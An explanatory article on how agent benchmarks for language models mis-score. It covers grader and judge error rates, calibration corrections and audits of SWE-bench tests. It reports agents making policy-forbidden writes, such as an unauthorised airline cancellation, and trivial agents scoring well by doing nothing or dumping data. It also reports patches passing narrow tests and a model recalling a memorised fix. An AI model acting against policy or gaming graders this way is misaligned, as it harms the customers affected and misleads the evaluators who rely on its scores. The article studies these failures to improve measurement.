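# Validity threats in evaluation harnesses for LLM agents: graders, judges and tool behaviour

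## How an agent evaluation turns behaviour into a score

In an agent evaluation, an AI system attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, changing a flight booking or finding a fact on the web, and a set procedure decides whether it succeeded. AI companies publish scores from these evaluations when they release models, and researchers use them to track progress. A score is meant to describe the system under test, but it also depends on the wording of the task, the behaviour of the tools, the speed of the machines and the grading procedure. Any of these can change the score while the system stays the same, and researchers call such influences threats to the validity of the evaluation.

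The system under test is an agent, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query, a web search or a command on a computer. A language model only produces text, so a program has to turn that text into tool calls, return the results to the model and end the loop. This program and its prompts are called the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The same model can therefore get different scores in different scaffolds.

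The agent acts on an environment, meaning the files, databases, websites or simulated services that its tools can reach. The harness is the infrastructure that sets up each task, starts the agent, enforces limits, records what happens, grades the result and adds up the scores. (Some authors call the scaffold an "agent harness", which can cause confusion.) A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether the run succeeded.

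What an agent says in its trajectory can differ from what happened in the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the conversation and one that reads only the database may reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader marks as successes. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run each task several times and report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task 75% of the time, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. A coding assistant that may try again can be useful with a high pass@k, but a customer-service agent needs a high pass^k because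 each customer gets one attempt.

### Four ways of grading

Most agent benchmarks decide success in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them.

When an agent writes software, the grader usually runs tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, accepts a patch if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do. Such a grader checks the program's behaviour only on the inputs that the test writers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting package seaborn, which had a bug in fitting curves to data with missing values. The test blanks out the same rows in both variables. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each variable separately and raised an error if the two columns then differed in length. The patch passed,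 although it would fail on any dataset where one variable has more missing values than the other.

When an agent changes something other than code, the harness can compare the final state of the environment with an expected state. After the agent stops, the grader inspects a database, file system or application settings, and ignores what the agent said about its work. This method assumes that the expected state is correct, that no other state would be equally good, and that the comparison covers enough of the environment. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, checks only the parts of the state that are relevant to the task, so Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

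A program can grade short-answer questions by answer matching, which compares the agent's reply with a stored string. If the two must match exactly, a correct reply with different wording fails. If the stored string only has to appear somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, and a reply that negates the correct answer also passes. Neither variant shows how the agent arrived at its answer.

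The fourth method uses a judge, a language model that is given the final answer or the trajectory, along with some instructions, and returns a verdict. A judge can grade free text and open-ended tasks that the other methods can't, but its users have to rely on it to read and calculate correctly. One task in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of real websites, is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted it. Unless a judge also receives the state of the environment, it has to rely on the agent's account of its own actions.

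Human experts can also grade runs, and evaluators often use their verdicts to check the automatic methods. Experts are too expensive and too slow to grade every run of a large benchmark.

### One airline request from start to finish

The benchmark tau-bench simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. Its maker, Sierra, dates it to June 2024 in *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of a later version. In each task, a second language model plays the customer from a script. The agent receives a written policy on what it may and may not do, and tools for reading and changing a database of reservations or orders. The agent does not see the reference solution, which is the sequence of actions that the task's writers consider correct.

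Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 runs on the second version, tau2-bench, and describes one in detail. A customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead it calls the tool `cancel_reservation`, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

The grader now builds the expected database by replaying the reference solution on a fresh copy of the original data. For this task the reference solution changes nothing, so the expected database is the same as the original. The grader then compares it with the database the agent left behind and finds a cancelled reservation that should still be active.

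The comparison is half of the reward. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the airline tasks with the grading unchanged, sets out the rule as a product of two conditions:

reward = D × C

D is 1 if the final database equals the expected one, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the agent has told the customer every fact on the task's list of required facts, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a run is either 1 or 0. Here D is 0, so the reward is 0 whatever the agent told the customer.

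No term in this product directly measures compliance with the policy. A breach lowers the score only if it makes the final database state wrong or keeps a required fact from the customer, so some breaches go uncounted. Im reports that Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8 to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was the expected one. For example, an agent might skip a check that the policy requires and happen to make a change that the check would have allowed.

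The state comparison scored the cancellation run correctly. Im also gave the conversation to a judge, and the judge passed it. The exchange was smooth and the customer got what they asked for.

State comparison can give wrong scores when the reference solution is wrong. Princeton's public leaderboard uses a cleaned version of tau-bench's airline tasks that, according to its *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the original 50. The maintainers dropped the others because of faults such as answer keys with wrong passenger details or cancellations the policy forbids, ambiguous instructions, and travel dates already in the past. Zhu and colleagues had marked tau-bench's reference solutions as manually verified, based on the account in the tau-bench paper, so a documented check by a benchmark's makers is weak evidence that its answer keys are right. Sierra has since corrected expected actions and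 ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, often after outside audits.

A reference solution can also be defensible but too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. Comparing databases cannot establish whether the grader was wrong, because that depends on whether the task should measure skill at solving the customer's problem or obedience to the policy's intent.

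### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues reviewed agent benchmarks to draw up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for auditing them, and they reduce the question of whether a score can be trusted to two equivalences:

has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ gets a positive verdict

Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent without the ability succeed, or when a broken tool or an impossible instruction stops an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes a failed run (false acceptance) or fails a successful one (false rejection).

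To test tau-bench against this standard, Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns immediately without calling a tool or sending a message. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model of 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The reason is that the airline set contains many requests that a good agent should turn down, like the forbidden cancellation or a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, so D is 1 for an agent that does nothing. Many of these tasks also have an empty list of required facts, so C is 1 even if the agent tells the customer nothing. On those tasks, a silent agent gets the full reward without looking up the ticket, reading the policy or answering the customer.

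A second trivial agent, which outputs all the data it can access, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the required fact was a short string such as "4", which is bound to appear somewhere in a dump of the whole database.

Zhu and colleagues describe the do-nothing result in one place as a failure of task validity and in another as a failure of the checks on outcome validity. Both readings are fair, depending on what counts as doing the task. If the task is to leave the database alone, the grader is right to pass the silent agent, but an agent can succeed without knowing the ticket rules. If the task is to check the booking and refuse the customer, the silent agent has failed and the grader is wrong to pass it. Adding the reason for the refusal to the list of required facts would fix either problem, because C would then be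 0 for an agent that says nothing.

The 2026 paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes tau-bench's comparison of databases as capturing "whether the agent understood the task", but a do-nothing agent earns points on the refusal tasks without understanding them. A competent agent earns the same points by looking up the booking and explaining the rule, so the do-nothing agent's 38% does not mean that every agent's score is 38 points too high. However, the score cannot distinguish between the two agents. The 38% is therefore a baseline for the airline tasks, and an agent that scores 35% has done worse than one that does nothing, rather than mastered a third of the tasks.

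Deleting the refusal tasks would not help either, because the benchmark would then reward an agent that grants every request. Refusal tasks catch agents that act when they should not, which is a common problem. In Im's airline runs without extra safeguards, 19.3% ended with a database write that the policy forbade.

### Noise, bias, and a grader that repeats itself

A pass rate can differ from the quantity it estimates because of random noise or bias. Random noise raises the score in some evaluations and lowers it in others, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Bias shifts the score in the same direction each time, so more runs narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

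Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on each of 50 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so it could easily score 43% in one evaluation and 57% in the next. Ten runs per task reduce the standard error to about 2 points. The do-nothing agent, by contrast, has an airline score of 38% in every evaluation and a pass^k of 38% for any k, because its behaviour never varies. Its score has no run-to-run noise, but is entirely bias as a measure of customer-service skill.

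Measurement theory also distinguishes between reliability and validity. A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and valid if the verdict is right. In Im's study, a judge that graded every run twice repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of the runs. Two graders that each passed a random half of the runs would agree on 50%.

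Disagreement between the graders does not show which one is wrong, and the wrong answer keys in the airline set are a reason to doubt the databases too. Im therefore had two people independently label 120 of the runs. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden write, and the judge had passed at least 10 of those. Eleven cases are too few for a precise error rate, but the judge was consistently wrong on this kind of failure, so the common check of asking the same judge again would not have exposed these errors.

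An agent's consistency is separate from its grader's. Princeton's leaderboard reports each agent's accuracy and its outcome consistency, which measures how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. One agent with an accuracy of 32.1% has a consistency of 0.69, largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks, while another with an accuracy of 78.5% has a consistency of 0.50.

### Where faults enter

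Some faults are in the task itself. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which one task required a script but didn't specify a file path. The tests checked only one particular path, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. Other faults are in the grader. For example, a program that requires replies to begin with "Answer:" will reject a correct reply in a different format. A judge may also rate an unsuccessful conversation as successful because it is fluent.

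Tools and machines can cause an agent to fail even when it has done nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that the websites in WebArena limited how many requests an agent could send, which kept some agents from finishing their tasks. They also note that the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, contain fixed time limits, so the same code may pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. After the runs, somebody has to compute the score from the logs and decide what to do with any run that crashed before it was graded.

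When a task depends on looking things up, how the agent accesses the documents also affects its score. Sierra built a set of banking tasks on 698 internal documents and let agents access them in several ways. With the same documents, models did better when they could explore the files freely through a terminal than when they had to use semantic search, which retrieves passages by similarity of meaning.

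## How grading errors distort scores and comparisons

A pass-or-fail grader can reject a successful run or pass a failed one. False rejections lower its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of successful runs that it passes. False acceptances raise its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of failed runs that it passes. Screening tests for disease make the same two kinds of error, so epidemiologists worked out decades ago how these errors distort a measured rate. Their algebra applies to any pass-or-fail grader, although most recent work on agents and language models concerns judges.

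### From error rates to a graded score

Let p be the agent's true success rate and q the pass rate that the grader reports. Passes come from successful runs, which make up a share p and pass at the rate TPR, and from failed runs, which make up a share 1 − p and pass at the rate FPR:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = FPR + J × p, where J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the outcome. The graded rate is a linear function of the true rate, with intercept FPR and slope J. An imperfect grader with a positive J therefore tends to overstate the success rates of weak agents and understate those of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. With this judge,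 an agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets a graded rate of 42%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time gets 87%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of 75%.

If both error rates are known, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

p = (q − FPR) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. It requires J to be above zero, and it becomes unstable as J approaches zero because any error in q or FPR is divided by J.

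In practice, evaluators have to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of runs for which they have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of runs that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in the calibration set. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 that passes 58% of 500 runs, with 50 failed and 50 successful runs for calibration. The usual 95% interval around the raw score is 58% plus or minus 4.3 points. The corrected score is 60%, plus or minus 9.2 points. Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited number would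 leave a margin of 7.5 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate except at a few values of p, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The evaluators could instead have used those 100 labels to measure the success rate directly, without a judge. The margin would have been about 9.6 points, so this fairly good judge helps little. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that a judge equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time before calibrating it can beat direct labelling, and even then only for success rates in the middle of the range.

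The correction assumes that the trusted labels are true and that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the calibration runs as on the runs being scored. If an answer key is wrong, as many were in tau-bench's airline tasks, the formula recovers the pass rate under the wrong key. The second assumption can fail when the runs being scored come from a new agent, which can change the judge's error rates. The share of successes may differ between the two sets, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to the alternatives when a calibration set is old or was collected for another purpose.

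### Comparing two agents

Most evaluations compare agents, often a new version with its predecessor. Say the old agent truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new one on 65%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 for both. The graded rates are 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 58% and 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 62%. FPR cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

q(new) − q(old) = J × (p(new) − p(old))

The true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4, an effect epidemiologists call attenuation. The agents stay in the right order, but the difference is harder to detect. With a J of 0.3, the same gap would shrink to 1.5 points.

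The result changes under differential error, where the judge's error rates depend on which agent it is grading. Suppose the new agent writes unusual solutions and the judge passes only 80% of its successes. Its graded rate is then 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 55.5%, and the better agent appears 2.5 points worse. Differential error can also favour the new agent. If the judge still passes 90% of its successes but also passes 20% of its failures, because they look convincing, the graded rate is 65.5% and the gap widens to 7.5 points.

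Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. First, write the new agent's graded rate as it would be with the old agent's error rates, and add whatever is left over:

q(new) = FPR(old) + J(old) × p(new) + δ

The remainder δ is the differential component. It is the change in the new agent's pass rate that comes only from the judge's different treatment of its runs:

δ = (TPR(new) − TPR(old)) × p(new) + (FPR(new) − FPR(old)) × (1 − p(new))

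Subtracting q(old) = FPR(old) + J(old) × p(old) then gives the graded gap:

q(new) − q(old) = J(old) × (p(new) − p(old)) + δ

In the example with the missed successes, δ is −0.10 × 0.65, or −6.5 points. Adding this to the attenuated gap of +4 points gives a graded gap of −2.5 points. The comparison error, which is the graded gap minus the true gap, is −7.5 points, and attenuation accounts for only 1 point of it.

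The ranking reverses when δ has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than J(old) times that gap. Here the threshold is 4 points, which a fall in TPR from 90% to just under 84% would exceed. If the new agent were only 1 point better than the old one, a fall of about 1.3 points would be enough. Successive versions of an agent are often close, so small differences in how a judge grades them can decide which one scores higher.

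### A judge that ranks agents backwards

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an accurate judge can reverse a whole ranking. They consider questions with two possible answers and a judge that grades against its own answers. Every model tested is strictly better than the judge, in that it answers correctly whenever the judge does.

An example with 100 questions shows why the order reverses. The judge's answer key is right on 80 of them. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. Model A matches the key on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both it and the judge get wrong, so the judge gives it 95%. Model B matches the key on the 80 and on only 5 wrong answers, so it gets 85%. Each correct answer beyond the 80 differs from the key and lowers the model's score by one percentage point.

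The proof requires both the two-answer format and strict superiority, conditions that real evaluations rarely meet exactly. With more than two answers, the judge and the model it grades can give different wrong answers, so some of the judge's rejections are right by luck. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed, even though the judge's own accuracy was 79%. A judge that reads an agent's trajectory or sees test output has more to go on than its own answer, so the result applies to judges that are weaker than the agents they grade and have to solve the task themselves.

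### Equal treatment on every task is not enough

Li shows that hiding the agent's identity from the judge doesn't rule out differential error. Even if the judge grades any two equally good attempts at a task in the same way, its overall error rates can differ between agents, because they succeed on different tasks and successes are easier to recognise on some tasks than on others. If the new agent's extra successes are on tasks with long, unfamiliar solutions, the judge's overall TPR for that agent falls.

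Only tasks on which the two agents' outcomes differ contribute to the true gap and, under this kind of equal treatment, to the expected graded gap. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the new agent solves 15 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved, for a true improvement of 5 points. If J is 0.4 on the gained tasks and 0.8 on the lost ones, the expected graded gap is (15 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.8)/100, or −2 points. The expected scores therefore rank the old agent higher, even though the judge treats both agents equally on each task. The simple shrinkage by J requires TPR and FPR to be equal for the two agents across the whole benchmark, a condition that neither implies equal treatment on each task nor follows from it.

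### Correcting a new agent with an old agent's error rates

Because labelling runs is expensive, evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once, on the old agent, and use them to correct the scores of every later agent. This is called transported or shared calibration. It would be justified if error rates were stable, as Lee and colleagues assume, and they mention that the rates could be allowed to depend on features such as response length. Li analyses what happens when the rates have changed.

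The proof takes one more step from the formula for q(new). The correction subtracts FPR(old) and divides by J(old):

(q(new) − FPR(old)) / J(old) = (J(old) × p(new) + δ) / J(old) = p(new) + δ / J(old)

The estimate differs from the new agent's true rate by δ/J(old). If the old agent's true rate is known from its labels, the comparison is off by the same amount. This result assumes that J(old) is positive and that the old error rates are known exactly. The correction removes the attenuation but enlarges the differential component, δ, because it divides δ by J(old), which is below 1.

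In the running example, the correction gives (0.555 − 0.10)/0.80, or 56.9%, for an agent whose true rate is 65%. It increases the comparison error from 7.5 points to 8.1. The table shows the same calculation for the three versions of the example, all with a true gap of +5 points.

| Judge's error rates for the new agent | New agent's graded rate | Graded gap (points) | Gap after correction with the old rates (points) |
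|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10 (as for the old agent) | 62.0% | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| TPR 0.80, FPR 0.10 | 55.5% | −2.5 | −3.1 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.20 | 65.5% | +7.5 | +9.4 |

In every row, the corrected gap is the graded gap divided by 0.80. Applying one set of error rates to both agents can only widen the gap between them, so it can't correct a reversed ranking. When δ works against the better agent, the borrowed correction increases the comparison error if the judge has reversed the ranking, and reduces it if δ is too small to cause a reversal.

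*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proves that, with shared error rates, the graded gap is J times the true gap, so any method that recovers the true gap from the graded one has to divide by J. Fiedler also tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. The judges saw a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to say whether it led to the right option. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting with error rates measured on Qwen, for which J was only 0.38, increased this deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, entirely on the wrong side of zero. A second judge produced the same kind of error, a deficit of 21.8 points after correction.

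One safeguard is to check whether J is the same for both agents before sharing a calibration, and Fiedler recommends reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check clearly showed a difference on the biology questions. But on the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, and shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind under both judges when the true gap between the models was 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore treats the check as necessary but not sufficient. Part of the problem is that J is the difference between TPR and FPR, so a judge that is 5 points more lenient towards one agent, on both successes and failures, has the same J for both agents but a δ of 5 points. Comparing TPR and FPR separately would reveal this, but it requires labels for the new agent, which shared calibration was meant to avoid.

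Labels for each agent remove the bias that comes from using shared error rates, but the corrected estimates can still be very imprecise if the judge is poor. With separate calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the biology gap under Mistral Large had an interval from −64 to +53 points, because J for Gemma was only 0.09.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often justify a judge by its agreement with people, meaning the share of runs on which both give the same verdict. This number combines false acceptances, which raise an agent's score, with false rejections, which lower it. A judge with 90% agreement could raise one agent's score by 10 points, if all its mistakes on that agent are false acceptances, and lower another's by 10, if they are all false rejections. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, 90% agreement guarantees the right order only for agents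 more than 20 points apart. For agents that differ by a point or two, the guarantee would require agreement above 99%. This is the worst case, and a judge that makes similar mistakes on all agents will do much better, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the mistakes are similar.

Agreement also looks high when almost every run has the same outcome. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement A with the agreement E that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated:

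kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass 80% of runs and agree on 80% of them, they would by chance both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the runs and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The agreement expected by chance, E, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each grader passed half the runs and they still agreed on 80%, E would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

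In a more extreme example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but their kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". If the 53 shared verdicts are instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rises to 0.77.

Because of this dependence on the mix of outcomes, kappa can fall as an agent improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a kappa of 0.80 against the true labels when the agent succeeds half the time, but 0.59 when it succeeds 90% of the time. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the effect to very common outcomes and to differences in how accurately raters classify each outcome. Kappa is still useful for exposing a judge that agrees by chance. For example, a judge that passes a random 90% of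 the runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has 82% agreement, no bias in its average score, and a kappa of 0. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, and it isn't enough on its own to correct a score.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses labels in a different way. It takes the judge's pass rate on a large number of runs and corrects it by the judge's average error on a small labelled sample:

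estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs + (true success rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled runs

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. It also passes 72 of 100 labelled runs, but only 64 of those 100 actually succeeded. The judge overestimates success on the labelled runs by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled runs is 70 − 8 = 62%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that confidence intervals for estimates corrected this way are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions. The judge can be biased, and biased differently for each agent, as long as each agent has its own labelled runs, randomly sampled from the runs being scored.

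Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same in the labelled and unlabelled runs. That average depends on the success rate as well as on TPR and FPR, so labels from an easier set of tasks give a biased estimate even if TPR and FPR stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction, by contrast, remains valid when the success rate changes, as long as TPR and FPR do not.

A poor judge can make the plain version worse than ignoring the judge. Consider an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40. The variance of a single label is 0.24, but the variance of the judge's error is 0.278, so even with unlimited verdicts 100 labels do the work of only 86. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, presents a tuned version that gives the judge's contribution a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the verdicts carry no information, the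 best weight is zero and the estimate falls back on the labels. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, the effective number of labels is multiplied by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels across runs. For the poor judge ρ² is 0.17 and the factor is 1.2, so 100 labels do the work of 120. For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, ρ² is 0.63 and the factor is 2.7.

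Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this factor, given pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly sampled runs and no model of how the judge behaves on particular inputs. They also prove that the factor is at most 2 whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the success rate of the model it grades. The better of the two judges above agrees with the truth 90% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply when it grades an agent with a 60% success rate. Once an agent's success rate reaches 90%, the limit applies, and the factor for the same judge is 1.6. A judge therefore saves less expert labour on strong agents, where evaluators most want to save it. The limit of 2 doesn't apply where checking work is much easier than doing it. Choosing which runs to label, instead of sampling them uniformly, may also help a little.

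The gain in precision can also be close to zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' own ratings of AI output, and the best judge explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. With so little variance explained, a tuned correction can reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%. Recalibration removed almost all the average bias, but so did a constant fitted without any judge. A small average error after calibration is therefore not evidence that the judge's verdicts are informative.

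### Why comparisons gain less

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can label both runs of each task and analyse the difference, which is 1 if only the new agent succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The judge's two verdicts give a predicted difference. The limit on the gain has the same form as before, but ρ is now the correlation between the predicted and true differences, which is usually lower.

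Li derives how much lower under simplifying assumptions. The judge's error rates are the same for both agents, each verdict depends only on the outcome of its own run, and the outcomes and the judge's errors vary equally for the two agents. Then

gain for the comparison = gain for a single score × (1 − r) / (1 − s)

where "gain" is the amount by which the multiplying factor exceeds 1, r is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes across tasks, and s is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions of an agent tend to solve the same tasks, which makes r large, and those shared successes cancel in the true difference. The judge's errors cancel only so far as it makes the same mistake on both runs. With r at 0.6 and s at 0.2, the better judge's factor of 2.7 for a single score falls to 1.85 for a comparison. If s were larger than r, the comparison would gain more than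 the single score, but in Li's data the factors were lower for comparisons on every benchmark, at 1.04 to 1.30 against 1.13 to 1.64.

Running both agents on the same tasks is worthwhile even if the judge adds little. When r is 0.6, labelling both runs of each task without using the judge reduces the variance of the estimated gap by 60% compared with labelling the same number of runs on separate sets of tasks.

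## Reviews of tasks and tests: correct work rejected, wrong work passed

The most direct way to find a grader's errors is to read each task alongside its tests and check whether a correct solution would pass and a wrong one would fail. Engineers and AI agents did this for several widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and reported faults in a sixth to two-thirds of the tasks. Much of that range comes from differences in how they chose tasks and what they counted as a fault.

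### Tests written for one fix

Each task in SWE-bench and its successors pairs a bug report, or issue, from the code-hosting site GitHub with the change a developer made to fix it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs the tests that came with the developer's change, which are hidden from the agent. The developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may check details that another correct fix would not share.

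SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to screen out such tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

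In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, enforcing implementation details that a correct fix does not need. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking functions the problem description never mentions. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is about pylint's diagram generator ignoring type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention the name. If an agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function with that name, the test file crashes on its import line and the agent fails.

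The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a package for symbolic mathematics. A developer fixed three separate faults in the function `nthroot_mod` with a single change. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model found them difficult. The figure equals about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share for the whole benchmark could be higher, since nobody re-examined the other 362. Reviewing the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong work, because a model passes tasks with very weak tests every time.

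In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) screened all 500 tasks for tests that require unstated details. They gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and tests but not the reference fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both judges answered no. On 206 held-out validation tasks, the pair caught 89% of the known faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the known sound ones.

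Putting these error rates into the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the estimate only slightly, from 23.4% to 22.5%. But the sound tasks in the validation set were clear-cut, since all three human annotators had approved them and at least 90% of the top agents had solved them. The judges may well raise more false alarms on the harder tasks in between.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Counting them as successes would raise each submission's score by 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so as a control, they also had the model loosen the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the 61%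 are therefore probably wrong patches that passed because the tests were weaker, but that is unlikely to explain all of them.

Unscreened tasks may be much worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) covers SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training, and counts a test as too strict only if the test, when run, rejects a concrete alternative fix. By that standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) were faulty. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but models from two families had to judge whether the alternative was correct. For 128 of the tasks, only one family upheld the verdict.

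### Memorised solutions

An agent can pass a narrow test if its model learned the reference solution in training. Some models have, because many companies train on the public repositories that SWE-bench draws from. OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and decided to implement it.

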